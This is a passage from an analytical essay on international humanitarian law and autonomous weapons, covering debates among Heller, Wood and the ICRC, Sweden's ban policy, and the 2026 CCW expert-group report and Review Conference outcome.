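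The ICRC also denies that technical safeguards can replace human precautions. A mechanism that switches the weapon off does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, and neither do a commander's advance instructions. But the user of an AWS also has to judge in advance, so the ICRC wants tight limits on use, including a requirement that no civilians be in the area.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that much of the opposition to AWS compares machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no fear or anger. He cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in danger. He predicts that AWS will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever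 have.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a later reply to his critics, Heller (2025) proposes a comparative test. A state may use an AWS in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon is able to comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons may soon meet this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He also accepts that some situations require human judgement, such as encountering two boys playing with toy guns.

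Heller argues that IHL mostly has a "machine logic". It generally uses visible behaviour to divide people into combatants and civilians, or into those fighting and those surrendering. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and one who secretly wants to give up has not surrendered until he shows it. Heller thinks ordinary soldiers can follow the rules only because they are this simple. The ICRC's examples show that the logic has exceptions. The case of the weapons thief depends on his motive, and Heller himself lists waving a white flag as a sign of surrender, although states disagree about what it means. His best reply is that people are also very bad at reading each other's intentions, so a hard case for a machine may be just as hard for a soldier.

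Two responses to Heller's 2023 article question the comparison itself. Bo, who co-wrote the SIPRI report, responds in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). In passages Heller quotes, she objects that there are no clear benchmarks for human decisions in targeting, and that accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield. She also thinks the more relevant question is how people and machines will work together. Schwarz and Renic stress, in a passage Heller quotes from *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), that machines have no conception of the value of life.

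Heller answers that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, and cannot expose them to a realistic fear of death in an exercise. He concedes that people tend to trust machines too much, but adds that they sometimes ignore good advice from a machine. If an AWS would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, he sees no moral reason to reject it for lacking human understanding.

This is a strong reply to the claim that human involvement always makes war more humane. It is weaker against the ICRC's legal argument, which does not depend on people being good at these judgements. Attackers would still have their duties under Article 57 even if a machine could do better. However, a commander who studies a weapon's record and surroundings before launching it also makes a human judgement. The wording of Article 57 does not show that the commander must judge each target separately, so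 the argument depends on how much can change between launch and strike.

### Attacks, weapons and the drone in the command centre

Nathan Wood, a researcher on military ethics, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the rule of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. He accepts that an autonomous anti-tank weapon might hit construction machinery that resembles its targets. That makes some uses unlawful, but others may be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital, no available weapon is more discriminating and the risk to civilians is not excessive. This reasoning could justify the smaller-area use in the worked example. Wood thanks Heller for comments on the article, so their views are not entirely independent.

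Wood also thinks critics ask too much of machines in recognising surrender and injury. The law protects an enemy who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and does not require the attacker to guess hidden intentions. It judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can often see that an enemy is incapacitated, while a pilot firing on the same trench usually cannot, and the law does not hold the pilot to the infantryman's standard. Wood would likewise judge the use of an AWS by what its sensors and position allow it to detect. The ICRC replies that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury, particularly in large numbers, may amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which IHL forbids.

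Wood's most challenging argument uses a hypothetical case. An enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers and between five and ten civilians, and destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed autonomous drone. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb because of the duty to minimise civilian harm.

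The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the civilians incidentally, whereas the drone selects them as targets. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre with the same intention. The drone is not an agent and cannot carry out an attack of its own. It only executes a process the attacker started, and a bomb is even less able to tell a cleaner from an officer.

The attacker in this case has only two options. If a remotely piloted drone were also available, and its operator could tell a mop from a rifle, the duty of precaution would favour that drone over both.

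If the only choices are the bomb and the autonomous drone, the answer depends on what counts as an attack, which the experts in Stockholm could not agree on. If the attack is the whole operation against the building, Wood's comparison works, and the drone is the more humane choice. The ICRC, however, treats each engagement of a specific person as an attack. On that reading, a user who expected the drone to make this kind of mistake has attacked a cleaner. The proportionality rule would not excuse this, because it allows only incidental harm to civilians.

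## Her advice to the Swedish government and the Geneva talks

Harrison Dinniss advised the Swedish government on autonomous weapons before the spring of 2019. According to her Humanitarian Congress Vienna biography, she had served on advisory groups on autonomous weapons and on cyber operations. The biography does not name the groups or give dates.

One possible match is a working group on autonomous weapons at the Swedish Foreign Ministry, which delivered its final report in November 2016. Two later groups at the ministry reported in May 2020 and April 2021, though the first of these could have started work before the biography appeared. *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)*, by the Swedish legal scholar Inger Österdahl, discusses the three reports without naming their writers, and Harrison Dinniss may have sat on a different body altogether. There is therefore no basis for crediting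 her with any of these groups' conclusions. Even proof of membership would reveal little about her own views, because the 2021 group set out to collect views from government ministries, the armed forces, the Swedish Red Cross, a women's peace organisation and several research institutions. No known source shows that she influenced the Geneva talks either, but her publications do bear on some of the clauses that states dispute there.

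### The ban Sweden wanted

The 2021 group's report called for an effective ban on autonomous weapons that cannot meet the demands of international law. This was also Sweden's official policy on what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Such a ban would not cover autonomous weapons that can comply with the law.

A ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL may also seem circular, because states already may not use them. Österdahl explains that a weapons review can stop a state from using such a weapon, whereas Sweden wanted to ban the weapon itself as well. The working group thought a ban could contain two kinds of obligation. States would have to outlaw LAWS that cannot respect distinction, proportionality and precaution, or the rule against unnecessary suffering. They would also have to keep people in control throughout a weapon's life, with a clear chain of command, and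 ensure that the weapon behaves predictably in use. The duty of control would add more to the law, because the group found no explicit requirement of human control in IHL.

The Swedish armed forces supported human control because commanders want to achieve the effects they intend and no others. The armed forces therefore saw no military justification for giving up meaningful control. They added that control allows a state to hold decision-makers and operators accountable for the results. Many critics of LAWS also support human control, but they and the armed forces might define it differently. An officer might be satisfied with setting a weapon's limits before launch, while a campaigner might want a person to approve every strike.

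The working group had no such definition. Its members agreed almost unanimously that Sweden should use the phrase "meaningful human control", but left its definition to later international work. States had not agreed on what LAWS are either. Österdahl points out that no such weapon yet exists under a demanding definition, while armed forces already have them under a looser one. The group accepted that a ban must make clear what it bans. It also wanted to exempt research on LAWS for defence or protection, but Österdahl finds it unclear whether the exemption would cover research on weapons that might turn out to be unlawful.

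Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner similarly tied the legal implications of military technology in general to its design and use. Many lawyers reason this way, so the resemblance is not evidence that she helped shape Swedish policy.

### How the Geneva talks work

Autonomous weapons first came before the United Nations (UN) as a human rights question. In 2013 Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the Human Rights Council that humans might lose control over life-and-death decisions. States then took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. After several years of informal meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Any party to the treaty may attend, and about 80 states have done so, along with the ICRC, campaigners and academics.

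The GGE and the CCW's other meetings decide everything by consensus, so a single state can block a text. This keeps the main military powers in the talks and means that they have accepted any text that is adopted, but it also limits agreement to what the least willing state will accept. In 2021 the GGE failed to agree on recommendations for that year's Review Conference, the periodic meeting where the parties decide on the treaty's future.

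The group did agree on eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. Five of them bear directly on the legal questions:

- IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, including LAWS.
- Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law. It may take various forms at different stages of the weapon's life.
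- States must ensure accountability for these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law prohibits its use.

The principles do not bind states by themselves. The last one closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, so parties to the Protocol already have that duty. The third does not answer the hardest question, which is how much interaction is enough.

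### Sweden on human control

In August 2020 Sweden sent the GGE a commentary on how to put the principles into practice. Sweden considered the principles on IHL and human-machine interaction the most fundamental, and called human control over the use of force a key objective. By this it meant that commanders and operators must understand the weapon and have the ability and skill to control it. An operator who has a stop button but doesn't know what the weapon is about to attack would not have control in this sense.

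Sweden also wanted every weapon to be predictable and reliable enough that its operators could always be certain it would work as they intended. No weapon meets that standard if it is taken literally, and the experts who met in Stockholm in 2022 did not expect certainty. More practically, Sweden suggested that measures of control should depend on the context, and that the type of target and limits on space and time were likely to be important.

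Weapons reviewers examine a weapon's characteristics and planned use. In the commentary, Sweden wanted them to also consider how operators interact with the weapon and how manuals and training deal with that interaction. Reviewers in doubt can ask for more information or further tests. They then approve the weapon, reject it, or demand changes and limits that would make it lawful.

Sweden considers how a weapon is planned to be used, which is close to Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner's preference for judging a weapon by its intended design and normal effects. They also warn about filtered information, which Swedish reviewers could check for in an operator's display.

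Sweden doubted that states could ban particular technologies, because civilian and military developers use the same ones. That helps explain why it aimed its ban at unlawful weapons. It conceded that states had yet to work out and agree on what human control requires in practice.

The latest policy statement Österdahl cites is from 2021, when Foreign Minister Ann Linde told parliament that Sweden was working within the CCW towards an effective international ban on LAWS that do not comply with international law. Sweden spoke at UN consultations in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It did not speak when the CCW's parties discussed LAWS at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. It is therefore uncertain whether the 2021 wording still describes Swedish policy.

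### Is existing law enough?

Russia told that meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It considers IHL fully applicable, wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, and thinks LAWS can reduce the harm of war. The United States wanted states to spell out how existing rules apply and to exchange information about their practice. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that both countries oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient.

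Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, told Al-Monitor that some supporters of new rules see a gap in accountability, because IHL places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. Austria, another supporter, fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way.

The ICRC wants limits that go beyond existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons triggered by people, partly because police forces might adopt them, and human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. In its example, a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to carry troops may be back in civilian use by the time the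 weapon strikes.

Opponents can fairly reply that the rule of distinction already protects the bus, but under that rule each commander must still predict whether the bus will be carrying troops. The ICRC's proposal would remove the need for that prediction. It would also prevent some lawful attacks, such as one on a convoy of borrowed lorries in an area with no civilian traffic. A state's view of the proposal will therefore probably depend on how much it trusts commanders' predictions.

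Singapore said at the September meeting that it shares the hope for binding rules but thinks a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using LAWS. Österdahl observes that the countries most able to develop them tend to be the least willing to accept new rules.

### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In den Bosch introduced a running draft, known as the rolling text, at the group's second session in 2024, and delegates revised it from then on. The group adopted its final report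 on 4 September 2026.

The report contains the first description of LAWS that the group has agreed on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from that December, had described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, he also distinguished two ways of choosing targets. If the attackers have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves, that is a "specific group of targets". If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it determines which ones to attack, the description covers it.

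According to In den Bosch, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy added that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated that these terms set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander who sets suitable limits and then launches the weapon could be exercising enough control. If Türkiye is right, and if the Swedish working group was right that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, control remains only a means of complying with other rules.

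Statements by the ICRC and several governments show how much the text changed:

| Issue | Drafts from 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgement | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with fewer measures |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | A ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | No such ban |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Left out, but people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects |
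| Material changes to a weapon's mission or targets | A human must authorise them | Left out |
| Modified weapons | A new legal review | Left out |

Some of these changes came from disputes over single words. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the adoption, In den Bosch explains why he had deleted one paragraph. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it belongs in treaties, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

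Despite the omissions, Additional Protocol I still prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and Panama insisted that nobody may read the report as contradicting existing obligations. But states lost a chance to agree on what that prohibition means for LAWS. The ICRC told the September meeting that the report restates general rules without giving the specific guidance that developers and users need. The United States said the group had needed more time on how IHL applies and on when to review modified systems.

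Harrison Dinniss's work with Kleffner bears on three of the disputed points, though they do not discuss any of these clauses:

- **Predictability.** On their account of intent and knowledge, an operator who can foresee less is harder to convict, so a requirement of predictability would help prosecutors as well as civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) makes a different argument for it, that human control is not meaningful without it.
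- **Understanding.** Their concern about filtered information supports the clause on understanding a weapon's effects, and would also support a stronger clause covering what operators see during an attack.
- **Modified weapons.** Reviewers who follow their approach have reason to look again when new software changes a weapon's design or normal effects.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

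The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and was due to end on the 20th, but delegates finished after 4 a.m. the next day. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the delegates agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be binding. Around 100 of the 128 parties had wanted binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed.

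Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the final days. He favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about the closed sessions, but his account is consistent with Farge's report of the outcome. A clear majority began the week supporting a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the proposal's main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. The majority then gave up the guarantee of a protocol in favour of "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

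At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The deal gives states a deadline and an instrument to work on, but any party can still prevent the instrument from being adopted or from becoming binding.

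Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. The Swedish working group had considered this in 2021 and identified two routes: a convention through the UN General Assembly, or one that committed states would negotiate and pay for outside the UN. Either would avoid the CCW's consensus rule, but the group doubted that any of the leading military and technological powers would take part.
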